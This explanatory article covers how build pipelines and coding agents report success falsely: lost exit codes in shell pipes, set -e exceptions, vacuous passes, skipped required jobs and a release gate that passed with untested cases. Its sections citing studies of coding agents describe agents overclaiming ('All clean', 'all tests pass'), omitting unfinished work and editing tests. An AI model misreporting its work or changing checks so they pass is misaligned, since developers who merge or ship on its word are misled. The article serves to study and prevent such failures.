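# False success in automated software pipelines and coding agents

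## What is a false success, and how does software report success?

A false success is a report that work was finished or checked when it was not. A build server may show a green mark beside a job that published nothing. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. It may write that all tests pass when it ran only some of them. Somebody then acts on the report by merging the change, shipping the product or giving the agent its next task.

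People rely on such reports because the full record is too long to read. *On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025), a study of automated builds at the telecommunications company TELUS, reports that the log of one build job can run to thousands of lines and 50 megabytes. The study defines a silent failure as a build job that is marked successful but did not complete all of its task. Engineers at TELUS described jobs that were supposed to build and publish a container image (a program packaged so that it runs anywhere) but signalled success when the image store held no new version.

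Coding agents add a second kind of report, a prose summary that developers read when they return to a task they handed over. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that this summary is often the main account of what changed, both for the developer and for any later agent that resumes the job. But agents run the same test programs in the same shells as everyone else, so any errors in those tools' results carry over into the agents' reports.

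### From exit code to work report

Suppose a web shop has a function that adds 20% tax to an order. A test for this function is a few lines of code that call it on an order of 100 and compare the result with 120. The statement that compares the two values is called an assertion, and the test fails if they differ. If a programmer breaks the function so that it leaves out the tax, it returns 100 and the test fails.

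A test runner is a program that collects tests and runs them. Like nearly every program, it returns a number, called the exit code, when it ends. pytest's *Exit codes* lists the seven that this common Python test runner uses. It returns 0 if it found tests and all of them passed, and 1 if some failed. The other codes mean that the user interrupted the run (2), an internal error occurred (3), the command was mistyped (4), no tests were found (5) or there were too many warnings (6). With the tax missing, the runner returns 1.

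The shell receives that number. A shell is a program that carries out typed or scripted commands, and Bash is a widely used one. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash manual, says that zero means success and anything else, up to 255, means failure. This gives programs one way to signal success and many ways to signal failure. Bash returns 127 if it cannot find a command, 126 if it finds the file but cannot execute it, and 128 plus the signal's number if a fatal signal ended the program. The rule is a convention with exceptions. GNU's *Exit status*, the matching page for basic commands such as `ls` and `sort`, lists fourteen commands that use other values or attach other meanings to 0 and 1.

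Bash stores the exit code of the most recent command in `$?`, and the next command overwrites it. A script normally returns the exit code of the last command it ran. So the test runner's exit code of 1 reaches the script's caller only if the test command comes last, the script stops when that command fails, or the script saves the code before running another command and returns it at the end.

On most teams the script runs on a server. In continuous integration (CI), developers commit code often to a shared repository, and a server builds and tests each change automatically. In the CI service of GitHub, a code-hosting site, a change starts one or more jobs. A job is a set of steps that run on the same machine, and it has its own pass or fail status. Each step is a shell script or a ready-made action. The exit code determines the status. GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions* lists 0 as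 "success" and every other integer as "failure". *Scripts and job logs*, from the rival site GitLab, states that a job fails, and its remaining commands do not run, as soon as one script command returns a nonzero exit code.

This step reduces the runner's seven codes to two values, which the web page displays as a green or red mark. A developer has to open the log to tell whether a red mark means a wrong tax calculation or a mistyped command, and has little reason to open it when the mark is green.

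Next comes the gate, a check that must pass before a change goes into the main code or out to customers. Developers propose a change through a pull request, a page that shows the new code beside its test results. The owner of a repository can protect a branch (a line of development, such as the main one) and name the checks that a pull request must pass before anyone can merge it. The gate looks up a stored status instead of rerunning the tests, and GitHub's *Status checks* notes that anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check. A green mark is therefore a record that a person or program wrote, usually based on a real test run. In the shop's case everything works, so the 1 fails the job, the mark turns red and the gate blocks the change.

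When a coding agent runs the tests in a shell, there is one more step, in which the model receives their output as text. The record of the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs is called the transcript, or in some papers the trajectory. When the agent finishes or pauses, it writes a work report, its own account of what it did and found. Yang and colleagues break such a report into claims, which are statements that a reader can check against the transcript.

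Each program up to the gate applies a fixed rule to a number. In the last link, the model instead writes the sentence "all tests pass" based on the text in its context, and nothing in the mechanism forces that sentence to agree with the exit code.

### Where the term stops

An ordinary bug that a working test missed is not a false success. Suppose the tax function is right for an order of 100 and wrong for orders above 10,000, and no test tries a large order. The test ran, could have failed, and passed, so "The tests pass" is true even though the shop has a bug. But a report that claims more than that can be a false success. Yang and colleagues describe a database task that required the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent wrote "All tasks complete", but for tables whose key already combined several columns, its code returned before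 ensuring that the indexes existed. The passing result on the CI server reflected an ordinary gap in the tests, but the agent's statement was a false success because it covered tables that the code did not.

A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next with the same code. Aïdasso and colleagues group flaky tests with network faults and overloaded servers as causes of intermittent failures, in which a job is marked as failed although nothing is wrong with the change. A silent failure is the opposite error, in which a job is marked as successful although its work is unfinished. A flaky test may well pass when rerun, but a script that discards its exit code will report success however often it runs. Developers are also alerted when a job is marked as failed. According to the TELUS study, silent failures typically stay hidden until a developer notices that something is missing, such as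 a file that the job should have produced or a new version that never reached production.

A correct result that is described inaccurately is also not a false success, though the boundary is less clear here. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent created four new task files and reported that the list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had grown to 10. They reasonably count this as an unfaithful claim, since they study the accuracy of reports in general. But the agent had created and committed the files, so only the count was wrong. If it had listed eight new files by name and four of them did not exist, that would have been a false success.

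The quality of the work therefore does not determine whether the agent's report is accurate. An agent that stops halfway and says so has reported accurately. An agent can also do good work but give a false account of it, and the narrower term "overclaiming" covers this case. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response that reports work the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. The paper's example is an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. The agent's review may be sound, but the user is left with the false belief that the file was read.

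Silence is harder to classify. Suppose an agent is asked to review forty files, reads thirty, and hands in a review that does not mention the other ten. It has made no false statement. Smyth and colleagues call this an omission, distinguish it from an explicit overclaim, and count both as misleading. Under the definition used here, an omission becomes a false success when the agent presents the review as finished, and handing in a review usually implies that it is finished.

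Researchers also differ on how much evidence they need to fault a claim. Smyth and colleagues require that the agent's own record contradict it. Yang and colleagues also include claims that go beyond what the records establish, though they note that an unsupported claim is not necessarily untrue. The broader criterion makes sense for reports of checking. If an agent writes that it verified a fix but it verified nothing, the report is false even if the fix works.

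A false success does not require intent to deceive, and it misleads whoever merges the change equally with or without it. Most false successes in ordinary build automation involve no intent, as when a shell returns 0 after a failed test. Whether language models intend to deceive is an open question that a transcript does not settle, but anyone can compare a claim with the recorded commands. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition for the same reason.

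### Five ways it arises

The test for the earlier shop function, which leaves out the tax, should stop the change, but there are five ways it may not.

A job can report success even though its check failed. For example, if a job's script is `pytest; echo finished` and a test fails, `pytest` returns 1 (failure), but `echo` then returns 0 (success), and the shell passes on the 0. GitLab warns users that when a job combines several commands in one string, only the last command's result counts.

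A false success can also occur because a check never runs. For example, a rule meant to skip the tests for documentation changes may match too many files, so the test job doesn't start. GitHub reports the status of a skipped job as "Success" and doesn't block the merge, even if the check is required. A job that does run can also skip checks. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that passed although one of its parts had run neither of its two checks. A pass that results from having nothing to check is a vacuous pass.

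A void check is a test that runs to completion but would pass whether or not the thing under test is broken. For example, a test that calls the tax function but asserts nothing about the answer, or compares the answer only with itself, passes whether or not the function adds the tax. It looks healthy in the log, which shows that it ran.

The fourth way is to change the check until it passes. Somebody edits the assertion to expect 100 instead of 120, deletes it, or marks the test to be skipped. This is hard to police because people often change tests for good reasons. If the government had abolished the tax, 100 would be the right answer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment in which four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps. Such edits were expected because the task asked for new tests, so flagging every edited test file would have raised hundreds of alarms.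 A narrower screen looked for assertion lines removed from an existing test file, new skip markers, and code that passed the agent's version of the tests but failed the originals. It found no new skip markers and no code that passed only the agent's version.

Last, the report can include claims that no one checked. This can happen even when every test the agent ran really did pass. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a tool that inspects code for formatting and other errors, and filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line contained the number of files and a note that no fixes had been applied. The agent wrote "All clean." The line established only that Biome had run, and a later run found a formatting error.

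Real cases mix these causes. The Biome filter could discard a warning before the agent saw it, which is a lost signal, and the agent then overstated what was left. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because a remedy for one does little for another; saving the exit code, for example, does not fix a test that has no assertions.

### Two symbols for three states

Several of these failures occur because checks can report only pass or fail. Jeon calls green "a two-symbol alphabet asked to carry three states". The third state is being unable to tell whether something works, because a file was missing, a server did not respond, or no test matched.

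Some old tools have a separate exit code for a check that could not be carried out. *Command exit status*, a teaching page on the Unix shell, shows that `fgrep`, a command that searches a file for a piece of text, returns 0 if the text is there, 1 if it is not, and 2 if the file does not exist. Git, which most developers use to store the history of their code, has a `bisect` command that looks for the change that introduced a bug by running a script on one old version after another. The script returns 0 if the version is good, 125 if it cannot be tested, and any other number from 1 to 127 if it is bad. `bisect` skips the versions that cannot be tested.

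A script that calls `fgrep` can easily lose this distinction. Suppose a job should pass if the build log contains no line with the word ERROR. A natural way to write this is `! fgrep ERROR build.log`, where the exclamation mark turns an exit status of zero into one and any other status into zero. If the log has no such line, `fgrep` returns 1 and the job passes. If the log doesn't exist, perhaps because the build crashed before writing it, `fgrep` returns 2 and the job still passes.

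Tools differ in whether they treat the third state as a success or a failure. pytest exits with code 5 when it finds no tests, and a CI server treats that like any other failure. This is the safer mistake, but some users dislike it, and the documentation points them to a plugin that changes the code. GitHub records eight possible conclusions for a finished check, including "neutral", "skipped", "stale" and "timed out". According to GitHub's help page on required checks, however, "skipped" and "neutral" count as successful, so a gate lets both through.

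Jeon's remedy is to add a third value, "unable to determine", and to make it fail the build. The drawback is that a failed build can then mean either that the product is broken or that a check could not run, and somebody has to open the log to find out which.

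## How does a failed command end up as a passing build?

A build can pass after a command fails because the CI server receives a different command's exit code. In `pytest; echo finished`, it receives the exit code from `echo`. A pipe (`|`), which feeds one command's output into the next, can cause the same problem, and it is harder to spot because the two commands look like one.

Suppose the web shop is written in JavaScript. `npm run build` compiles it, and the team wants to keep the compiler's messages in a file. The usual tool is `tee`, which copies whatever it receives both to the screen and to a file:

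```bash
npm run build | tee build.log
```

Now a programmer makes a typing error and the code no longer compiles.

1. The compiler prints an error, and `npm` returns 1.
2. `tee` copies the error message to the screen and to `build.log`. It has done its job, so it returns 0.
3. The pipeline (the shell's name for commands joined by pipes) returns 0. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, its exit status is that of the last command unless an option called `pipefail` is on.
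4. The script ends with 0 and the CI server marks the step as successful.
5. The next step deploys whatever is in the output folder, which may be incomplete or left over from an earlier build.

Anyone can reproduce this in Bash with `false`, a command that does nothing except return 1:

```bash
false | tee build.log
echo "$?"                  # 0
false | tee build.log
echo "${PIPESTATUS[@]}"    # 1 0
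```

Bash keeps the exit code of every command in the latest pipeline in a list called `PIPESTATUS`. The failed command's 1 is still there, but the next command overwrites it, as it overwrites `$?`.

Anguishe's *The Pipeline Was Green for Three Weeks* describes a project that used this line and shipped a broken build on every run for three weeks, while the error sat in `build.log`. The post names no project, so the story is hard to check, and it promotes the author's own scripting guide. A better-documented case is Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on language models. A commit message in its *Integration Tests* says that CI was failing "but the error was eaten by the pipe", and that the task now runs with `pipefail`.

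### Why the fix needs two options

With `set -o pipefail`, a pipeline returns 0 only if every command in it succeeded. Otherwise it returns the code of the rightmost command that failed, so `false | tee build.log` returns 1. Anguishe describes the returned code as the first nonzero one, which is wrong when several commands fail. For example, `(exit 3) | (exit 2) | true` returns 2. GNU's *The Set Builtin* notes that the option is off by default.

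Many scripts begin with `set -e` instead, which tells the shell to stop as soon as a command fails. This doesn't help here. `set -e` acts on the exit code of the whole pipeline, and `tee` has already made that 0. But `pipefail` isn't always enough by itself either, because the shell carries on to the next line after a failure. Suppose the build and the deployment are in one script:

```bash
npm run build | tee build.log
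./deploy.sh
```

If the build fails and `deploy.sh` itself works, the four combinations give these results:

| Options set | Pipeline returns | Does `deploy.sh` run? | Script returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | yes | 0 |
| `set -e` | 0 | yes | 0 |
| `set -o pipefail` | 1 | yes | 0 |
| both | 1 | no | 1 |

Turning on both makes some healthy pipelines fail. `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which is often fine. A less obvious problem came up in the discussion of Nathan Weeks's proposal, *Add set -o pipefail*, to add the option to POSIX, the standard that Unix shells follow. One participant pointed to `grep "$pattern" largefile | head -n1`, in which `head` takes one line and quits. If `grep` is still writing at that moment, it fails because nothing is reading its output, and `pipefail` reports the failure. This depends on timing, so the same line might pass on an idle machine and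 fail on a busy one. Another participant suggested replacing `head -n1` with `sed -n -e 1p`, which prints one line but reads to the end of the input.

The standard's maintainers accepted the proposal anyway, and most build scripts should accept the false alarms too, since they at least get noticed. A script that needs more precision can read `PIPESTATUS`. jif-oai's *Better bazel test logs* describes how the CI workflow for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves the console output with `tee` and takes the build tool's own exit code from `PIPESTATUS[0]`.

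### What the CI services do by default

Whether the `tee` line makes a job pass or fail therefore depends on how the CI service starts the shell. *Does a GitHub action step use set -e semantics by default?* (2023), a Stack Overflow page, quotes GitHub's documentation on its three ways of doing this. CloudBees' *jobs.&lt;job_id&gt;.steps[*].shell* documents the same difference between leaving the shell unnamed and naming Bash. Atlassian's *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* gives the defaults for Bitbucket, and CircleCI's *Step Should Fail but Job Finished Successfully* gives them for CircleCI.

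| Service and setting | `set -e` on? | `pipefail` on? | Failed build piped into `tee` |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions, no shell named | yes | no | passes |
| GitHub Actions, `shell: sh` | yes | no | passes |
| GitHub Actions, `shell: bash` | yes | yes | fails |
| CloudBees, no shell named | yes | no | passes |
| CloudBees, `shell: bash` | yes | yes | fails |
| Bitbucket Pipelines | yes | no | passes |
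| CircleCI | yes | yes | fails |

On a Linux machine with Bash installed, a GitHub step that names no shell runs in Bash, yet adding the line `shell: bash` can turn a passing build into a failing one because it also turns on `pipefail`. In *Default non-Windows bash is not invoked as documented*, johnstevenson complained that GitHub's documentation implied `pipefail` was on in both cases. Lightrun's *Default non-Windows bash is not invoked as documented* reproduces the reply, which was that customers can run jobs on their own machines, and those may have only a simpler shell. If `pipefail` were on wherever Bash was present, a script could fail on one machine and pass on another, which would be confusing to debug. That is a fair concern, but leaving `pipefail` off by default keeps the results consistent by letting the failed build pass on every machine.

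### Failures that `set -e` ignores

Even with both options on, the shell ignores some failures by design. The Wooledge wiki's *Why doesn't set -e do what I expected?* explains that many commands return a nonzero code just to show that a condition is false. For example, `if [ -d /foo ]` tests whether a folder exists, and a script that exited whenever the folder was missing would be useless. GNU's list of exceptions covers commands tested by `if`, `while` or `until`, commands whose result is inverted with `!`, and every command in a chain of `&&` ("and then") or `||` ("or else") except the last.

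The exception for `&&` affects some very ordinary lines. `npm run lint && npm test` checks the code's style and, if that succeeds, runs the tests. If the style check fails, the tests never start and the chain returns 1, but `set -e` doesn't stop the script, because the command that failed wasn't the last in the chain. If the script ended there, it would still return 1. Bitbucket, however, adds a command of its own after each line. Atlassian's *Why does Bitbucket Pipelines pass build steps despite previous command failure?* shows the script it generates from the line `false && true`, which amounts to this:

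```bash
set -e
false && true     # returns 1, and the shell carries on
printf "\n"       # returns 0, and so does the script
```

Atlassian's advice is to put the commands on separate lines.

The exceptions also reach inside functions. Here a team has put its checks into a function:

```bash
set -e
check() { false; echo "still running"; }
check && echo "all checks passed"
```

On its own line, `check` would stop the script at `false`. Because `&&` follows it, the shell ignores `set -e` throughout the function. The function prints "still running" and returns the 0 from `echo`, so the script announces that all checks passed. Calling the function with `if check; then ...` has the same effect. Writing `set -e` again inside the function doesn't help because, according to GNU's manual, it has no effect until the function has returned. Writing `false || return 1`, or calling `check` on its own line,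 prevents the false success.

Command substitution, in which the shell runs a command and inserts its output into another line, can also hide a failure. `version=$(false)` returns 1, and `set -e` stops the script. Inside a function, programmers often add the word `local` to keep a variable private, but `local version=$(false)` returns 0. Oil Shell's documentation explains that `local` is itself a command, and its exit code overwrites the one from `false`. The script then continues with an empty version number. Splitting the line into `local version` and `version=$(false)` lets `set -e` catch the failure. `echo "Version $(false)"` also returns 0, because `echo` printed successfully.

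### Nested shells and programs that return 0

The options belong to one shell, and a script that starts another shell doesn't normally pass them on. CircleCI warns of this, since its own strict settings stop at that boundary:

```bash
set -eo pipefail
bash -c 'false; echo finished'    # prints "finished"
echo "$?"                         # 0
```

The same thing happens when a job runs `bash test.sh`, so the options should also be at the top of `test.sh`.

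In other cases the shell handles the exit code correctly, but the program returned 0 in the first place. `curl`, the standard command for downloading files, does this when a web server answers with an error:

```bash
curl -o app.tar.gz "$URL"            # server answers 404: returns 0
curl --fail -o app.tar.gz "$URL"     # server answers 404: returns 22
```

By default, `curl` reports success if the server sends a complete response, even if that response is a "Not Found" page. A script that downloads `app.tar.gz` can therefore save the error page under that name. The `--fail` option makes `curl` return an error instead, but it can make matters worse in a pipe. Installation instructions often use `curl --fail "$URL" | sh` to download and run a script. On a 404, `curl` returns 22 and outputs nothing, `sh` receives an empty script and returns 0, and without `pipefail` the installation appears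 to have succeeded.

Test programs can have the same fault. The test framework for Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, handled only some of the ways a Python test can stop early. *Do not pass tests on unhandled exceptions*, a change to that framework, demonstrates the problem with a test made to exit with the message "fatal error". Before the change, the framework counted that test as passed.

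### Discarding the exit code with `|| true`

Sometimes a script's author discards the exit code on purpose. The command `true` always returns 0, so `pytest || true` returns 0 even when tests fail.

`|| true` is sometimes justified, such as when a cleanup command tries to stop a server that isn't running, or when `grep` finds no match and none is needed. Even then, a narrower form is often available. For example, `grep WARNING build.log || test $? -eq 1` succeeds when there is no match but still fails when the file is missing. Using `|| true` after a test command is much harder to justify, although it is a quick way to get a failing build to pass.

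Five CI workflows in GAIA, AMD's open-source software for running AI agents on personal computers, used `|| true`, which hid test failures. The project removed it in May 2026, so pytest's exit code now determines the result. As an acceptance test, the repair plan required that a text search for `|| true` in the test workflows find nothing.

One respectable motive for `|| true` is to let the remaining tests run after the first failure. A script can do that and still fail at the end, and GAIA's repair added this kind of bookkeeping to the Linux test of its command-line program. In outline:

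```bash
code=0
pytest tests/cart     || code=1
pytest tests/checkout || code=1
exit "$code"
```

The repair left one problem in GAIA's own test command, `gaia mcp test`, for later. The function behind the command printed a red cross on every kind of failure and then returned normally, so the command still exited with 0, and no change to the shell script around it could have recovered a failure code.

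### Settings that allow a job to fail

CI services also let a team ignore failures without touching the script. In GitHub Actions the setting is `continue-on-error`:

```yaml
- id: tests
  run: pytest
  continue-on-error: true
- run: ./deploy.sh
```

If a test fails in a step with `continue-on-error: true`, GitHub records two results for the step. According to the documentation of Pkl, a configuration language with a library for writing GitHub workflows, `outcome` is "failure", while `conclusion`, the status after GitHub applies `continue-on-error`, is "success". The job continues and runs `deploy.sh`. The deployment step needs the condition `if: steps.tests.outcome == 'success'` to prevent this. The same condition with `conclusion` would let the deployment run.

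KodeKloud, a training company, suggests in its course notes using the setting to try out unstable configurations, which seems to me its best use. A team might run its tests on an unreleased version of Python to find problems early, without letting those problems block current work. KodeKloud also recommends the setting for uploading logs after a failed test. That works, but it marks the failed test step as passed. Putting `if: always()` on the upload step uploads the logs without hiding the failure.

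The setting does the most damage on a check that a gate relies on. *Un-mask required real-infra gates*, a repair to a small software project, changed it from `true` to `false` in two workflows that tested the product against real infrastructure. Until then, branch protection could not detect the failed steps it was supposed to block. After the change, broken tests would show up on the pull request instead of reaching the main branch.

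GitLab's equivalent is `allow_failure`, which applies to a whole job. The job keeps an orange warning mark, but the run as a whole counts as passed, so the failure remains visible to anyone who looks at the list of jobs. GitLab can also limit the permission to particular exit codes:

```yaml
audit:
  script: ./audit.sh
  allow_failure:
    exit_codes: 3
```

If `audit.sh` returns 3 for minor warnings, allowing only that exit code lets the run continue after a warning, while a crash or a mistyped command still blocks it. This is better than a blanket `true` if the program uses different codes for different problems.

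### How coding agents lose the exit code

Coding agents run into the pipe problem for a reason of their own. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and a test run may print thousands of lines, so an agent will often ask for just a few of them:

```bash
pytest 2>&1 | tail -n 5     # a test fails: returns 0
pytest 2>&1 | head -n 5     # a test fails: returns 0
```

`tail` prints the last lines of its input and `head` the first, and both return 0 here, just as `tee` did. `2>&1` sends error messages through the same pipe. Because pytest prints its summary at the end, an agent using `tail` can still read "1 failed" and disregard the exit code, but one using `head` sees only the opening lines and has no sign that the test failed.

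The exit code matters more when the agent makes another command depend on it. `pytest | tail -n 5 && git commit -am "Fix tax"` is meant to commit the change only if the tests pass, but it commits the change even if they fail, before the model has read any of the output.

An agent can also mistake a failure for an empty result. *Exit Code Masking in Shell Pipelines*, part of CLI Agent Spec, a guide to designing command-line tools for agents, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent lists a service's users and pipes the output into `jq`, a program that extracts fields from structured data. The service refuses the request because the agent has sent too many. The listing command returns 1 and prints an error message in the usual data format, `jq` finds no users in it and returns 0, and the agent concludes that no users exist. The example's filter, `.data[].id`, would actually make `jq`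 report an error because there is no list to go through. The example works as described with `.data[]?.id`, which suppresses that error.

The guide recommends `pipefail` but warns that an agent can't count on its being set. Writing the output to a file first avoids the pipe altogether:

```bash
pytest > test.log 2>&1; code=$?
tail -n 5 test.log
echo "exit code: $code"     # exit code: 1
```

The agent still reads only a few lines, one of which is now the test runner's own exit code.

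## How can a check pass when it never ran?

Most checks pass when they find no problem, so they also pass when they examine nothing. A test runner's exit code can therefore reach the CI server intact and still provide no information about the code under test.

In logic, "every test passed" is true if there were no tests, because no test exists that could make it false. Programming languages follow the same rule. In Python:

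```python
results = []                          # no test ran
failures = [r for r in results if r == "fail"]

len(failures) == 0                    # True: no test failed
all(r == "pass" for r in results)     # True: every test passed
any(r == "pass" for r in results)     # False: no test passed
```

The rule is sensible in general. If every test in each of two folders passed, then every test in the two folders combined passed, even if one folder is empty. The mistake is to take "no failures" to mean "the code works". The last line of the example would reject an empty run but accept one in which one test passed and ninety-nine never started. To catch that, a check must compare the number of results with the number expected.

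### What test runners do when they find no tests

A test runner may find no tests because somebody renamed a folder, mistyped a pattern or started the runner in the wrong directory. The table covers pytest, Jest for JavaScript, and Go's `go test` command.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| pytest finds no tests | fails (exit code 5) |
| Jest finds no test files | fails (exit code 1) |
| Jest finds no test files, with `--passWithNoTests` | passes |
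| Jest finds a test file that contains no test | fails |
| `go test` finds no test that matches the given name | passes, with the note "no tests to run" |
| `go test` finds no test files in a package | passes, with the note "no test files" |

Scott Logic's *Jest in AWS CodeBuild feeling ignored* (2024) describes tests that ran normally on a developer's local machine but that Jest could not find on AWS CodeBuild, Amazon's CI service. Finding the cause took a morning, but nobody mistook the empty run for a passing one because the job had failed.

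When Jest finds no tests, it fails with an error message that mentions `--passWithNoTests`, so a person or agent trying to make the check pass can do so without running any tests. The option is reasonable in a repository where one command tests many packages and some have no tests yet. In a package that does have tests, it suppresses the failure that would show that Jest has stopped finding them.

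Go's test command passes by default when no test matches the requested name. One of Go's own tests, *test_match_no_tests.txt*, runs `go test` with a name that matches nothing and checks for a line that begins with "ok" and includes the note "no tests to run". De Oliveira Filho later added that note to the summary line, in *cmd/go, testing*, so that developers could spot a pattern that had matched nothing. A person reading the log can see the note, but a CI server acts on the exit code, which is still 0. I can see why Go works this way, since developers often run one named test across a whole project and most packages won't contain a test of that name.

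A test run can also report success without running some or all of its tests. Before Go 1.16, if a Go test called code that ended the program with `os.Exit(0)`, none of the later tests ran, and the 0 signalled success. Such a test now counts as failed, according to the Go 1.16 release notes. Pytest has a separate exit code for runs in which it finds no tests, but if it finds ten tests and all ten carry a skip marker, it returns 0.

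### Skipped jobs and empty lists

On GitHub, a required check can pass even though its job was skipped. A workflow is a file that defines one or more jobs and the events that start them. If the workflow starts but a condition on one job is false, GitHub skips that job and marks it "Success", which lets the merge go ahead. If a filter on file paths stops the whole workflow from starting, GitHub leaves its checks "Pending" and blocks the merge.

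An overly broad rule for skipping tests on documentation changes therefore leaves pull requests stuck if it is a path filter, but lets untested code through if it is a condition on the job. People complain about stuck pull requests, and a team tired of them may well move the rule from the path filter to the job condition, where it gives nobody a reason to complain.

A failed job can also cause GitHub to skip the job that was supposed to block the merge. Here the team has made only `gate` a required check:

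```yaml
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: pytest
  gate:
    needs: test
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: echo "all checks passed"
```

If `test` fails, GitHub skips `gate`, and a skipped job may not block the merge. GitHub's advice is to use `always()`, which makes `gate` run regardless. In this example that isn't enough, because `echo` would then succeed after a failed test. The job also has to look at the result:

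```yaml
  gate:
    needs: test
    if: always()
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: test "${{ needs.test.result }}" = "success"
```

This version fails if `test` failed, and also if GitHub skipped it.

CircleCI faced the same choice when reporting jobs to GitHub. It had planned to report skipped jobs as successful, but according to CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it decided not to report them at all, so that a skipped job could not bypass a required check. If the check is required, GitHub keeps waiting for a report and blocks the merge.

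A job can also run normally on an empty list. Longshore's *Five Silent Failures in One Day* describes a check on a collection of plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The check was supposed to examine every plugin that a pull request changed. In May 2026, the command that fetched the list of changed files produced no output on the CI server. The next commands had nothing to filter and wrote an empty file, and the check reported "PASS: no plugin paths matched the PR diff". Two pull requests that added new plugins passed this way.

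Longshore blames an interaction between two options of the fetching command. The post doesn't demonstrate this, and because the line ended in `|| true`, an ordinary failure of the command would have left the same exit code. The repair removes `|| true` and adds a guard that fails the job if the fetched list includes the plugin folder but the filtered list is empty. This catches a broken filter, but the job would still pass if the fetch returned an empty list without an error. The job could be made to fail whenever the fetched list is empty, since a pull request nearly always changes at least one file.

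In another of Longshore's cases, a deployment job connected to a server, sent no command and disconnected. The server was supposed to start a deployment script whenever that job connected, but nobody had configured it to do so. The CI server still marked the job as successful.

### A release gate that passed in 48 seconds

The gate Jeon documents tested a system that detects certain conditions in stored sensor data. Each case ran a detection rule and compared the result with the expected one. On the recorded run, the gate returned PASS after 48 seconds, although it had run neither of the two cases that check for false alarms and only six of the eight that check for consistency.

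One missing database caused all of this, and five layers turned the error into a pass:

1. The CI environment waited for one database to become ready but had no such step for the other, which was reachable but uninitialised and answered "not found".
2. The step that loaded the test data caught the error, logged a warning that infrastructure was unavailable, and continued.
3. Each case that needed the database recorded an empty result and the status "unavailable".
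4. The gate left out the unavailable cases and counted violations among the rest. It never compared the number of cases that ran with the number that should have run.
5. A second rule treated "no answer" as "no inconsistency".

Some of these steps are perfectly reasonable. "Unavailable" was an accurate description of a case that could not run. The damage came from the two decision rules, which in outline amount to this:

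```python
ran = [c for c in cases if c.result is not None]

violations = [c for c in ran if c.result == "violation"]
no_false_alarms = len(violations) == 0       # True if nothing ran

consistent = all(c.agrees for c in ran) if ran else None
no_inconsistency = consistent != False       # True if nothing ran
```

`None`, Python's value for "no answer", is not equal to `False`, so the second rule passes. Six consistency cases returned results on the recorded run, and the rule could have passed on those alone. The false-alarm check is a clearer example because none of its cases ran.

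The builds kept passing for about two weeks. The only sign of a problem was the short run time, which most people would take as good news.

The repair moved the decision rule into a function that could run without a database, so that it could be tested. It also added the third result, "unable to determine", which fails the build. The gate now calculates the expected number of cases from the case definitions, so the number rises whenever somebody adds a case. The second rule, which used to pass unless the answer was false, now passes only if the answer is true. These strict rules apply automatically on the CI server but not on developers' machines, where a database is often missing for ordinary reasons.

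The next build failed on the same six of the eight consistency cases. It passed again only after the team had fixed the underlying gaps and all eight cases ran.

The team also wrote eleven tests for the repaired rule. Six of them failed on the old code because it passed an empty set of cases. The other five would have passed both before and after the repair, so a suite of only such tests would have missed the fault. Jeon therefore recommends testing every gate with an input in which nothing runs. This takes little effort, and I think it is the most useful advice in the paper.

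Similarly, Jeon asks people to establish what a count of zero means before they rely on it. If a rule reports no rejections, it may have checked inputs and accepted them all, no input may be able to break it, or it may never have run.

Even in the repaired gate, if a detection rule runs but detects nothing, the result appears on the console but does not affect the verdict. Separate work found one detector that cleared its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped detecting its condition, the build would still have passed.

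### Eight related cases

Jeon adds eight cases in which someone relied on evidence that did not establish the conclusion. Two come from the public projects LiteLLM, which routes requests to language models, and vLLM, which runs them.

| Evidence | Conclusion | What was wrong | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code comment about unlabelled demo rows | The sensor table contains such rows | The comment was about another database, and none of the table's 124,432 rows was unlabelled | Count those rows in the table |
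| A code search for one way of writing a label | The list of labels is complete | Two labels were missing | List the distinct labels in the data |
| A table definition with three columns | The live table matches it | The live table had eight columns | Inspect the live table |
| Backup files with plausible sizes and matching hashes | The files can restore the database | None of them would load | Restore them into an empty database |
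| The order of four tied rows in one run | The order is a property of the data | The database could return tied rows in any order | Run the query again |
| A cache lifetime set in LiteLLM | The cache uses that lifetime | Writes to one cache kept the 60-second default | Check the value where the program writes to the cache |
| A repository whose latest version contains no sensitive words | The words are gone | The previous commit still contained them | Search the history |
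| vLLM's count of free cache slots | That many slots are free | The count reached 15,692 in a cache of 8,192 | Compare the count with the capacity |

Some of these nine cases are not vacuous passes. The backup files, for instance, passed several real checks, but none tested whether a database could load them. In every case, a quick direct check would have shown whether the reported success was real. Seven cases, including the release gate, needed a single query, command or comparison. The table definition needed two queries, and the backups needed a trial restore that took a few minutes.

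Most of Jeon's eight rules turn these checks into habits. They require querying a system instead of trusting its comments or definitions, listing values from the data before calling a list complete, and using a file for its purpose before calling it valid. They also require giving tied rows a fixed order or stating that their order means nothing, and searching every place that may keep a copy of something after removing it. Two more rules, for record-keeping, are to attach a method and a time to each figure and to mark unconfirmed claims as unconfirmed. The last rule, the lesson from the gate, is that a check which counts violations must also count the cases it examined.

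Knowing these rules did not prevent the errors. Jeon counts eleven instances during the work on the paper, all in material or tools meant to prevent them. One is the case of the sensitive words that stayed in the previous commit. A script that searched new commits for identifying words reported success even if it had skipped every file. The script was in the repository, and Git was supposed to run it before each commit. But nobody had switched on the setting that tells Git where to find it, so it had never run automatically on that copy.

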